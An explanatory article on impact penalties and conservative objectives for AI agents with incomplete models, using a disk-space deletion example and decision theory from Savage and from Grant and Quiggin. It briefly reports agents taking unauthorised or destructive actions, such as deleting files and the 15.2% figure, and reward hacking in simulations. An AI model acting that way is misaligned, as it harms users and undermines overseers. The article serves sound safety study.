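# Impact penalties and conservative objectives for AI agents with incomplete models

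## What an agent's model leaves out, and what caution could mean

Impact penalties and conservative objectives are ways of building AI agents that do little damage when their instructions, or their picture of the world, leave something out. An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot, a controller that doses insulin, or a language model with access to someone's email and files. It chooses using a model of what each action leads to, and no such model is complete. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard this incompleteness as inevitable, whether engineers write the model by hand or a machine learns it from data. They describe a self-driving car whose makers have carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. The car may still drive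 through a puddle at full speed and soak people on the pavement, because its goal is to minimise travel time.

The soaking is a *side effect*, a change that the agent causes but that its task did not call for and its objective does not count. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, similarly defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. If a robot has to cross a room and breaks a vase in its direct path, the broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it.

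An *impact penalty* subtracts from the agent's score in proportion to how much an action changes the world, so breaking a vase lowers the score even if the objective doesn't mention vases. "Conservative objective" is a looser term that also covers agents that plan for bad cases, avoid gambles with widely spread outcomes, or stop short of the highest score they could find. The drawback of caution is that the agent also passes up actions that would have done no harm. Whether the caution is worth this drawback depends on what is missing from the model.

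### How an agent chooses

In decision theory, a *state* is a way the world might be, an *action* is something the agent can do, and an *outcome* is what follows when the agent takes an action in a state. The agent usually does not know which state it is in, so it gives each a probability. *Utility* is a number for how desirable an outcome is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the orthodox theory, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility.

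The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the calculation with three holidays. Someone likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and we set those utilities at 0 and 1. Suppose this person would be equally happy with a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and with a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4.

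Much of the work on side effects uses reinforcement learning, a set of training methods that applies the same idea to a sequence of choices. At each step the agent is in some state (its present situation) and takes an action, which a *reward* function scores with a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents as a case of maximising expected utility. Later rewards often count for less. In the standard set-up, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes, the agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

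The *Q-value* of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the expected total of these discounted rewards if the agent takes action a now and follows a given policy afterwards. If that policy is the best one available, the agent can behave optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value at every step. When there is only one step, the Q-value is the action's expected reward.

People either write the reward function themselves or train it on human judgements, and it captures only part of what they care about. Such a stand-in is usually called a *proxy objective*.

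### The disk-space example

Suppose someone tells an agent to free disk space, and the agent finds a large old folder. Deleting the folder has a modelled value of 10. Archiving it to slower storage, from which the owner can still recover it, has a value of 8 because it takes longer and frees a little less space. Leaving it alone has a value of 0. With probability q, the folder is someone's only copy of the files, and deleting it then causes a loss of 100.

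| Action | Copies exist elsewhere (probability 1 − q) | Only copy (probability q) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 − 100q |
| Archive | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion has an expected value of 10 − 100q, which is less than the 8 from archiving when q exceeds 0.02, and less than the 0 from leaving the folder alone when q exceeds 0.1. Between those two thresholds, whether deletion is a mistake depends on whether the agent can archive. At q = 0.05, deletion has an expected value of 5, so an agent without an archiving tool does better to delete than to do nothing. If it had the tool, deleting would be worth 3 less on average than archiving.

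Developers worry about similar cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It also recommends that when a user wants old promotional emails gone, the assistant offer to archive them. Current systems do make this kind of error. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language-model agents took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of test runs.

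An agent that knows q and the loss of 100 needs no special caution in this example. At q = 0.05 it will archive, because archiving has the highest expected value. The difficulty begins when the agent's calculation leaves out those numbers.

### Three gaps

The agent may never have thought of the possibility. Its model then has no state in which the folder is the only copy, so it compares 10 with 8 and 0 and deletes the folder. The statistician Leonard Savage used the term *small world* for the simplified set of states in which someone analyses a decision. Decision theorists call the agent's failure to consider a possibility *unawareness*. It differs from giving the possibility a low probability, because an unaware agent has no probability to raise when it sees evidence, as an agent with q = 0.001 does. Unawareness can do harm even when the objective is sound. Saisubramanian and colleagues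 mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The passengers did want the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars didn't know that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Engineers later added that knowledge.

Or the agent may foresee the outcome but have an objective that ignores it. Here the agent predicts that no copy of the files will remain, but its reward counts only gigabytes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that can see the scratch it left on a wall but has no information that scratches are bad.

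The remaining possibility is that the objective includes the outcome but gives it the wrong value. Suppose the designer valued the loss of an only copy at −5 when it should have been −100. Deletion is then worth 10 − 5q, which is more than archiving is worth until q reaches 0.4. Deletion also always beats leaving the folder alone, which is worth 0, because it scores 5 even when the loss is certain.

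All three are *unmodelled outcomes* in the broad sense that the agent's model or objective omits or misstates them. All three can lead to the same deletion, but they need different repairs. A user might warn the agent that many of these folders have no backup. If the agent had not considered this and its objective counts lost data, the warning is enough. If the objective counts only gigabytes, the warning changes nothing, however firmly the agent believes it. If the objective enters the loss as 5, a warning that raises q to 0.3 is not enough, because deletion still scores higher, at 8.5 against 8.

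A wrong value does not always lead to a wrong choice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of agents that exploit flaws in their rewards, defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. If q is 0.05 and the designer enters the cost as 60, deletion scores 7 when it should score 5, but the ranking is still archive, delete, leave, so the agent archives.

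Some experimental evidence suggests that omitting a concern or substituting another measure for it is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy objectives in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, and scored them by the true objective. Four of the proxies contained the right concerns with the wrong weights, and by the paper's count one of these led to a drop in true reward. The other five replaced a concern with a different measure, dropped it, or measured it over too small an area, and four of them led to a drop. One of these four rewarded high average speed when the designers wanted short commutes. Larger models learned to hold a car on the slip road so that it never merged, which kept the motorway fast but left the passenger stuck.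 Nine cases are few, however, and one of the apparently harmless misweightings, in the Atari game, did reduce the true reward when training went on for longer.

### How the problem entered AI research

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, philosophers then at Oxford, doubt that anyone could add everything missing from a powerful system's objective. They consider goals such as "filter spam" and "cure this person's cancer". Shutting down the entire internet satisfies the first, and killing the patient along with the tumour satisfies the second. A designer can add "and don't kill anyone", then "and don't imprison people", and so on, but the list has to grow with the system's power.

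They proposed giving the agent a general reason to change little instead of writing the list. Its utility becomes the value of the task minus a weighted penalty for impact, where impact is the difference between the world with the agent and a world in which nobody ever switched it on. They also capped the value of the task, so that a huge success cannot outweigh the penalty for a huge impact. They saw two difficulties from the start. The first is that every action alters the future in some way. If the agent cooks breakfast for an undecided voter, for example, it might swing a close election, and that should not count as high impact. The second is that an agent that avoids impact too well is useless. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, later summed up the aim as the "do nothing else" part of a task.

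*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the side-effects problem to a wider audience in machine learning. It lists "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five research problems about accidents. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalise that, but rooms also contain electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can name every disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" towards all the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task.

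Amodei and colleagues argue that disrupting the status quo is more likely to hurt than to help, because people have often arranged the world to suit themselves. This is plausible for an office or a disk full of somebody's files, but less so where the status quo is itself the problem. They also classify side effects as a result of the "wrong objective function", separate from failures caused by poor training data or too limited a model. Saisubramanian and colleagues' account doesn't fit that division, because it allows an agent with a perfectly good objective to cause side effects through ignorance alone. The question has come up again with language-model agents, though *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers in that area have mostly raised it when evaluating models.

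### Four kinds of caution

People who say an agent should be careful may mean quite different rules, and in the disk-space example those rules lead to different actions.

*Risk aversion* is a preference for a less spread-out gamble over one with an equal or somewhat higher average. One simple version scores each action by its average value minus half its standard deviation, a measure of spread. At q = 0.01 deletion has an average of 9, which beats archiving, but its standard deviation is about 9.9, so its score drops to about 4 and the agent archives. At q = 0.001 the average is 9.9 and the standard deviation about 3.2. The score is then 8.3 and the agent deletes. (The values here are rewards that a designer wrote down. Utilities that someone derives from choices between lotteries, as in the holiday example, already include that person's attitude to risk.)

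*Worst-case planning* ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst plausible result is least bad. Deletion has a worst result of −90 and archiving has a worst result of 8, so the agent archives at q = 0.01, at q = 0.001 and at any other q that it does not dismiss as implausible. It also archives if the cost is wrongly entered as 5 instead of 100, because deletion then has a worst result of 5, which is still below 8. But the choice depends on which cases are counted as plausible. If they include the archiving tool destroying an only copy, archiving has a worst result of −92, so the agent leaves the folder alone and the disk stays full.

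An *impact penalty* lowers the value of an action according to the size of the change it makes. Suppose deletion has an impact of 1, archiving 0.1 and leaving the folder 0, and the agent subtracts the impact times a *penalty weight*, λ, from each action's value. The agent then archives the folder once λ exceeds about 2.2, and does nothing once λ exceeds 80. This holds even if the agent's model has no concept of an only copy, because the agent can still see that deletion removes a folder. But if deleting the folder also breaks a payroll program that the agent does not know about, a penalty computed from the agent's own model will not include that change.

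*Limits on optimisation* weaken the push towards the highest score. A *satisficer* accepts any action that is good enough. With a threshold of 7, it accepts both deletion and archiving, and if it picks between them at random, it deletes half the time. That seems like little caution, but the benefit is clearer with a longer list of actions. Suppose the agent could also wipe every folder on the disk, for a modelled value of 50. An agent that maximises modelled value will certainly wipe the disk, while the satisficer will do so one time in three because it now has three acceptable actions. In an earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong separated this idea from impact penalties. He called a satisficer the most obvious route to reduced impact but judged it unlikely to work.

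| Rule | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | Possibility missing from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | delete | delete | delete |
| Risk aversion (average minus half the standard deviation) | archive | delete | delete |
| Worst-case planning | archive | archive | delete |
| Impact penalty with λ = 10 | archive | archive | archive |
| Satisficing at 7, random choice | delete or archive | delete or archive | delete or archive |

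The last column is the relevant one for incomplete models. Risk aversion and worst-case planning consider only the outcomes the agent has listed. When the harmful outcome is missing, deletion looks certain to score 10, so neither method discourages it. The impact penalty does better there only because someone chose a measure that counts deletion as a large change, and it penalizes deleting a folder of duplicates just as much. An agent that archives every folder scores 2 less than it would by deleting when copies exist elsewhere, and 98 more when they do not. Always archiving is therefore better on average than always deleting if more than one folder in fifty is an only copy, which is the same threshold an agent with the full model would use.

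## When a simplified model still gives the right choice

A gap in an agent's model matters when filling it would change which action is best. Every model leaves something out, so a gap alone is not a reason for caution. Someone choosing between two trains, for example, can ignore next year's weather without making a worse choice. Decision theorists have worked out conditions under which an omission does not change the best action, and side effects violate one of them.

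### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage noted that every decision has countless possible outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, illustrate this with a gift of a million dollars that looks like a sure thing. The recipient could still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or a stock market crash, or have a much better life than the money alone would suggest. A *grand world* describes all these possibilities, including everything the person cares about. A *small world* represents them all with one outcome, "gets $1 million".

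This grouping does no harm if the utility of the grouped outcome is the weighted average of the finer outcomes inside it. In the disk-space example, the loss of 100 from deleting an only copy could be such an average. Suppose 80% of only copies are old drafts, each with a loss of 25, and 20% are sets of tax records, each with a loss of 400. The average loss is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 400 = 100. If 5% of folders are only copies, the expected value of deletion in the finer model is 0.95 × 10 + 0.04 × (10 − 25) + 0.01 × (10 − 400) = 5. The coarser model also gives 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5. If we treated deletion as having a single outcome worth 5, archiving, worth 8, would still be the better choice.

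Decision theorists call this property *partition invariance*, because the answer doesn't depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Rules that respond to the spread of outcomes, such as risk-weighted utility, lack it, because averaging removes some of the spread. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that any reasonable theory of choice should have the property, and writes it in this form:

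U(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ given A) × U(A and Eᵢ)

Here A is an action, and E₁, E₂ and so on are any set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The probabilities and utilities on the right-hand side are both calculated assuming that the agent does A. Savage's formula instead gives each outcome a fixed utility, whichever action led to it. Joyce points out that this is guaranteed to be correct only in a grand world, where the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. For example, "space freed" is an outcome of both deleting and archiving. At q = 0.05 its true average value is 5 if the agent deletes and 8 if it archives, so a designer who gives it one value for both actions leaves out this difference.

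Working out these averages also requires knowing the grand world. As *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) describes it, Savage's solution was an ideal in which a person's utilities already reflect every consideration they have not spelled out, so spelling out more of them can never change the choice. The paper rejects this ideal and accepts that such changes happen. The disk-space agent supports the paper's view because its value of 10 for deletion was never an average that included files that have no other copy, so telling it about them can change what it does.

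Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply Savage's own theory outside a small world. On Binmore's account, Savage expected people to start from snap judgements, work out what they would believe after each piece of news they might receive, and revise the judgements until they were consistent. People can do this only if there are few enough possibilities to check in advance. Savage applied the proverb "look before you leap" to small worlds and "cross that bridge when you come to it" to large ones. Binmore compares using the theory everywhere to using Euclid's geometry on a round earth, where the angles of a triangle add up to about 180° in a field but to much more across a continent.

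Binmore's "small world" is a situation simple enough to examine in full, not a simplified model of a situation. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, describes three ways a situation can fail to be that simple. The agent may have no single set of probabilities, it may be unable to say what an action leads to in a given state, or its list of states may be incomplete. For example, the list is incomplete if the agent has never considered that something might be the only copy.

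How much a model can leave out also depends on the agent. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) models a learner that must guess which of N states is the true one but can store its beliefs in only M memory states. When N/M is small, its long-run guesses almost match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. As the ratio grows, it makes more mistakes, and it can do best by ignoring some states altogether, especially unlikely ones. A limited agent may therefore do best with a model that leaves things out. But Leung's learner only guesses at a state it cannot alter, so the result may not carry over to an agent whose actions change the state, as deleting a folder does.

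### Grant and Quiggin's theorem

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when someone who is aware of only part of the grand world will still make the choice that would be right with full awareness. They divide the grand world into events that nature determines, such as whether a hurricane hits Galveston, and the person's decisions, such as whether to buy flood insurance for a house in Houston. The person has thought of only some of these events and decisions.

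Let u_r be the utility of the considered part and u_u the utility of the unconsidered part. Grant and Quiggin's first condition is that total utility has the form

u = u_r + u_u + k·u_r·u_u

where k is a constant and both 1 + k·u_r and 1 + k·u_u are always positive. If k is 0, the two parts simply add up. If k is negative, doing well in one part makes doing well in the other worth less, and if k is positive it makes it worth more. Their other condition is that the considered events are statistically independent of the unconsidered ones. The theorem is that when both conditions hold, the action with the highest expected u_r is also part of the best plan in the grand world.

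The proof is short when k = 0. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected utility of a considered action a is

E[u given a] = E[u_r given a] + E[u_u]

The last term is the same for every considered action, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and u_r ranks the actions in the same order as u. If the unconsidered part includes the person's own decisions, those affect only u_u, and the person can optimise them separately. This case does not need independence, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the quantities are correlated.

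For any other k, we can multiply the utility formula by k and add 1, which turns it into a product:

1 + k·u = (1 + k·u_r) × (1 + k·u_u)

Independence is now necessary, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. With independence, 1 + k·E[u] = (1 + k·E[u_r]) × (1 + k·E[u_u]), and the last factor is positive and the same for every action considered. If k is positive, a higher E[u_r] raises both sides, so E[u] is higher too. If k is negative, a higher E[u_r] lowers both sides, which also means a higher E[u]. In both cases, the best action is the one with the highest E[u_r].

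Grant and Quiggin's example is a person with *constant absolute risk aversion*, whose attitude to a given money gamble does not depend on how rich they are. Such a person's utility for an amount of money c is 1 − exp(−αc), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. If the person has c_r from sources they have considered and c_u from sources they have not, then

1 − u = exp(−α(c_r + c_u)) = exp(−αc_r) × exp(−αc_u) = (1 − u_r) × (1 − u_u)

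This is the product form with k = −1. The result makes sense because forgotten money only makes the person richer or poorer, and that doesn't affect which gambles they like.

The small-world choice can be wrong if the forgotten money is correlated with the gamble. Suppose someone with k = −1 chooses between a fixed salary, with a utility of 0.5, and shares in the town's factory, with a utility of 0.8 if the factory thrives and 0.3 if it closes. At even odds the shares average 0.55, so the small-world choice is the shares. The person has not considered the value of their house, which has a utility of 0.7 or 0.1, also at even odds. If house prices are independent of the factory, total expected utility is 0.73 with the shares and 0.70 with the salary, so the shares are still better. If the house loses its value exactly when the factory closes, the shares give only 0.655 and the salary is better.

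Grant and Quiggin extend the theorem to people who become aware of more possibilities over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, later discoveries never lead people to judge that an earlier decision was wrong when they made it. Warning them about further possibilities would then only give them more to calculate. But Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent" and mention the precautionary principle as one rule of thumb that people use when such conditions fail.

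### Harm that depends on the action

The proof also requires that the considered action have no influence on the unconsidered outcome. Grant and Quiggin build this into their notation instead of listing it as a condition, by writing the unconsidered outcome as a function of unconsidered events and unconsidered decisions only. E[u_u] is therefore the same for every action and cancels. A side effect breaks this requirement, because an action the agent chooses for reasons within its model changes something outside the model.

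In the disk-space example, suppose the agent's model omits a 2% chance that the whole disk fails, with a loss of 200, whatever the agent does. The possible failure lowers the value of every action by 4, so omitting it doesn't change which action is best. Omitting the 5% chance that the folder is an only copy could change the choice, because that chance lowers only the value of deleting the folder.

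| Action | Agent's model | Adding a disk failure that strikes regardless | Adding the risk to an only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Archive | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Leave | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The agent that ignores the disk failure makes the right choice, and would do so even if the loss were two million instead of 200, whereas the agent that ignores the only copy chooses wrongly. The size of an omitted harm thus matters less than how much it differs between actions. When utilities are additive, choosing a over b remains right as long as a's unmodelled loss exceeds b's by less than a's lead in the model. Deletion leads archiving by 2, so an omitted side effect of deletion with an expected loss of 1 would not change the choice. At q = 0.05, the expected loss is 5, which reverses it.

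Harm can depend on the agent's action even if the agent doesn't cause the event that leads to it. Suppose the folder is a backup of files on another machine, which has a 5% chance of breaking down whatever the agent does. If the agent has deleted the backup, a breakdown destroys the last copy, but if it has archived the backup, the owner can recover the files. The expected values are the same as in the last column of the table. A designer therefore cannot leave an event out of the model just because the agent has no control over it.

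The theorem has a counterpart for agents that make a sequence of choices. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, study problems in which the agent's actions never affect part of the state. They give the example of a mobile-phone network, where the controller can change the settings but not the customers' demand. Let x be the part that the agent cannot affect and e the rest. If the reward is the sum of a term that depends only on x and a term that may depend on everything, the highest achievable value splits in the same way:

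V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

The agent's actions don't affect V_exo, so any policy that is best for V_end is best overall. The agent can therefore drop the exogenous term from its reward, but it may still need x in its model because V_end can depend on x. For instance, the best network settings may be different on a busy day.

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) show in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* that an agent learns faster when its designer assumes that its actions don't affect part of the environment. The agent can then learn how rainfall or share prices behave by watching them, whatever it does in the meantime. But the assumption has to be justified case by case. In the paper's reservoir example, a dam's controller releases water and is assumed not to affect the net inflow. Releases lower the water level, though, and if the reservoir's walls slope,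 this shrinks the water's surface, which changes evaporation and therefore the net inflow. The paper limits the assumption to reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. In the trading example, it notes that an investor's own trades can move prices, and cites earlier work in which the modeller accounts for this by changing the reward, which a designer can do only for influences they know about.

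### Does expected utility keep AI in small worlds?

Savage thought expected utility theory suitable only for small worlds, and AI researchers build systems that maximise expected utility. Naudé (2023) therefore concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, that the theory confines AI to small worlds such as chatbots and search engines. Concerns about alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what they are supposed to do without causing harm, may then be less urgent, and Naudé suggests that "safety issues" is a better name for the risks that remain.

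*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) still accepts the premise about Savage, that expected utility maximisation applies only to small-world problems, and contrasts these with ill-defined settings. But Naudé's conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument uses "small world" in two senses. An agent needs a list of states and outcomes to maximise expected utility, and that list is a small world in the sense of a simplified model. Having such a model doesn't make the agent's surroundings simple enough for anyone to examine in full. Savage was advising people on when to use the theory, and a program can still use it elsewhere. For example, the disk-space agent's tiny model doesn't record whether a file is the only copy, but the agent uses that model to delete real files.

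Researchers disagree about how far learning can close the gap between an agent's model and its surroundings. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It contrasts this with the view, implicit in much recent work, that neural networks converge on similar representations of the world as they grow. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) supports the big world hypothesis and argues that any agent must have less capacity than the environment that contains it. Neither view supports Naudé's conclusion, because a better model does not shrink the world that the agent acts on.

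Replacing expected utility with another theory wouldn't remove the difficulty either. *The small world's problem is everyone's problem* (Greco, 2023) argues that critics apply a double standard when they fault probabilistic decision theory for failing on grand-world problems but praise a rival theory for how it treats small-world ones. Grant and Quiggin give Naudé some support. They think the limits are sharper for formal decision theory because it needs a probability for every state and so in practice covers few considerations, while a rule of thumb can take rough account of many. But this is hardly a reason to worry less, since a narrower model is more likely to omit a side effect.

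Naudé's paper says that the agent should maximise E[U(L) − C(L)] instead of E[U(L)], where L is the agent's choice and C(L) is the harm that choice causes others. Because C depends on L, it generally does not cancel when the agent compares its options. Naudé calls accounting for such unintended consequences "a formidable problem".

The argument works better for some systems than for others. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, and a chess program that can only output moves can do little to affect anything outside its model. Naudé was writing about the narrow systems of 2023. More recent language-model agents, which sometimes take unauthorised actions, are harder to describe this way because they can act on things that their models omit. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which may or may not be convincing,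 between the decision and a gambler's choice in a game of chance. Unlike a gambler, whose bet does not affect where the roulette wheel lands, an agent that deletes someone's only copy of a file causes the loss.

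## When unforeseen harm justifies caution

Grant and Quiggin's 2008 theorem gives conditions under which an agent can safely ignore what it has not thought of. An unaware agent cannot check those conditions, because it would first have to think of the missing possibilities. It can still remember that earlier decisions went wrong for reasons it had not considered, and be more careful in similar cases. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) ask when such caution does better than maximising expected utility in an incomplete model.

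Grant and Quiggin compare an option that people understand well with one whose results depend partly on things nobody has considered. If most of those things are bad, an analysis of the known risks will overrate the poorly understood option. Environmental regulators often appeal to the *precautionary principle* in such cases. A well-known version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Grant and Quiggin treat the principle as a rule of thumb that removes some options before the agent compares the expected utilities of the rest.

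### How an agent can infer that it is missing something

Grant and Quiggin (2012) prove in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that an agent cannot discover its own unawareness by reasoning within its model. In their framework, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every course of events the agent considers possible. The agent is aware of all these possibilities and can describe no others, so the statement "there is something I am unaware of" is false in each of them.

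Past experience can support an agent's belief that it is unaware of something. Grant and Quiggin count a statement as supported by induction if the agent believes that it was true at some earlier point and does not believe that it was ever false. Suppose the disk-space agent deletes a folder in March and then learns that a payroll program needed it. The agent now believes that it was unaware of something in February. It doesn't believe that it was ever aware of everything, so it has inductive support for thinking that it is still unaware of something. One surprise is enough for this support, but the inference doesn't show how often surprises happen or how bad they are.

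Other people's blind spots can support the same conclusion. Grant and Quiggin adapt an example in which someone considers buying a firm. The buyer knows of a business opportunity that would raise the firm's value but has never thought of a possible lawsuit. The owner has thought of the lawsuit but not the opportunity, so both think the asking price is a good deal. Each can see that the other has overlooked something, so each has reason to suspect that they have overlooked something too. If either refuses trades in which the other side may know of a hidden loss, the sale does not go through.

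An agent that always distrusted its model could never act on it, so Grant and Quiggin also describe when experience justifies trusting it. If an agent has always noticed new possibilities at least three steps before they mattered, and the current task will end within three steps, it has some reason to think it has considered everything relevant. More generally, they suggest treating a problem as a small world when its complexity is below some threshold, and accept that surprises can still occur. The number of steps seems a poor measure of complexity for the disk-space agent, because deleting a folder takes one step and can still break the payroll program.

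### A project with an unforeseen hazard

In Grant and Quiggin's main example, a decision-maker has to approve or reject a project. Their version uses symbols, and the numbers here are one case that meets their conditions. The project brings a benefit of 10. The decision-maker knows of a hazard that has a 0.1 chance of causing damage of 20. There is also a 0.4 chance that the project instead carries a hazard the decision-maker has never thought of, which has a 0.1 chance of causing damage of 300. A study costs 1 and reveals which hazard the project carries, but not whether the damage will happen. Rejecting the project without a study is worth 0 whatever the hazard, so it is the *secure option*, the one whose results cannot surprise the decision-maker.

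Someone who trusts the incomplete model expects approval to be worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. As far as this person can tell, a study would never change the decision and would only reduce the 8 to 7, so they approve the project without one. The true expected value of doing so is

0.6 × (10 − 0.1 × 20) + 0.4 × (10 − 0.1 × 300) = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−20) = −3.2

An *unfavourable surprise* is an unforeseen outcome that leaves the agent worse off than the secure option would have. Under the strong form of Grant and Quiggin's principle, an agent with a secure option should exclude every plan that is open to unfavourable surprises. This excludes approval and guarantees a value of 0. It also excludes the study, because a study that reveals the unforeseen hazard leads to rejection and a value of −1 instead of 0. Grant and Quiggin think it "somewhat perverse" that a rule for coping with ignorance should forbid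 finding out more.

Their modified form therefore allows a plan open to surprises if the agent can add a *fallback option*, a way out that limits the loss. Here the agent would do the study, then approve the project if it carries the familiar hazard and reject it otherwise. This plan is worth 0.6 × 8 − 1 = 3.8, and a fully informed person would do the same.

### When each rule pays

Neither form of the principle looks worthwhile to an agent that evaluates it with the incomplete model. The strong form seems to give up 8 for nothing, and the study seems to waste 1. Grant and Quiggin therefore evaluate rules from the position of someone who can see the whole problem. They borrow the term *ecological rationality* from the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer, who applied it to rules of thumb that work because of features of the environment. For example, you can often guess which of two cities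 is larger by picking the one you have heard of, because people mention large cities more. A precautionary rule is ecologically rational in Grant and Quiggin's sense if its true expected value is higher than that of maximising expected utility in the incomplete model. They compare such a rule to advice from a fully informed adviser, which the agent can follow without being able to work it out. Experience with similar decisions can also justify the rule.

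In Proposition 1, Grant and Quiggin assume that the agent is unaware of part of the problem, that a secure option worth 0 exists, and that past experience supports the existence of unfavourable surprises. The strong form is then ecologically rational if and only if the plan that looks best in the incomplete model has a true expected value below 0. This follows directly from the definition, and they state it without proof. In the example, if s is the chance of the unforeseen hazard, approval without a study is worth 8 − 28s, so the strong form does better when s is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

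Proposition 2 compares the two forms. Let V be the value that the agent expects from its original plan, cₙ the cost of keeping a way out when there is no surprise, and cₛ the most that the agent can lose when there is one. A way out counts as a fallback option only if V − cₙ is greater than cₛ. In the example V is 8 and both costs are 1, so the condition holds. If such an option exists and the assumptions of Proposition 1 hold, the modified form does better than the strong form whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. To see why, let s be the probability of a surprise. The plan with the fallback is worth at least

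(1 − s) × (V − cₙ) − s × cₛ

When s is below 0.5, this is more than half of V − cₙ − cₛ, which is positive, while the strong form gets 0.

| Chance of the unforeseen hazard | Approve without a study | Reject | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.44 | 0 | 6.84 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | −3.2 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | −17.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Studying first is worth 7 − 8s, which is positive when s is below 7/8, so the modified form can do better even when a surprise is more likely than not. But when s is below 0.05, approving without a study does better, because the study loses more value than it protects on average.

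Raising the damage from 300 to 3,000 would lower the value of approving without a study to −111.2 but leave the value of studying first at 3.8. An agent with a reliable fallback therefore doesn't need to estimate how bad an unforeseen outcome could be. If the study sometimes misses the hazard, though, the size of the damage matters again. With damage of 300, studying first is worth more than rejecting as long as the study misses fewer than 47.5% of unforeseen hazards. With damage of 3,000, that limit falls to about 3%. The disk-space agent's fallback might be to archive the folder or ask its owner, and the size of the possible damage would matter there too if the archive were unreliable or the owner didn't know what was in the folder.

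The principle can also change who has a reason to look for hazards. Grant and Quiggin describe a company that receives a project's benefit while society bears the damage, and a regulator who decides whether the project goes ahead. If the regulator approves whatever looks good, the company gets 10 without a study and has no reason to pay for one that might lead to rejection. If the regulator rejects projects that come without a study, the company gets 0 without one. With a study that costs 1 and a 0.6 chance of approval, it gets an average of 5, so it pays for the study. Similarly, an AI agent whose reward ignores side effects gains nothing by checking for them unless somebody blocks unchecked actions.

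### Axioms that rank surprises last

An axiomatic version of Grant and Quiggin's theory followed in 2015. It splits each ordinary state in two, one in which the agent's understanding holds and one in which a surprise is possible. The known outcomes run from a worst, ℓ, to a best, m. Two more outcomes represent everything unforeseen, one of them worse than ℓ and the other better than m. There are four axioms:

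1. If an act has only known outcomes, the agent gives probabilities to the ordinary states but none to whether a surprise occurs. In each state it considers the range between the result with a surprise and the result without one. How it values that range depends on its attitude to ambiguity.
2. An act that might lead to the bad unforeseen outcome ranks below getting ℓ for certain.
3. An act that might lead to the good unforeseen outcome, and could not lead to the bad one, ranks above getting m for certain.
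4. When two acts belong to the same one of these three groups, the agent compares them as if the bad unforeseen outcome were ℓ and the good one were m.

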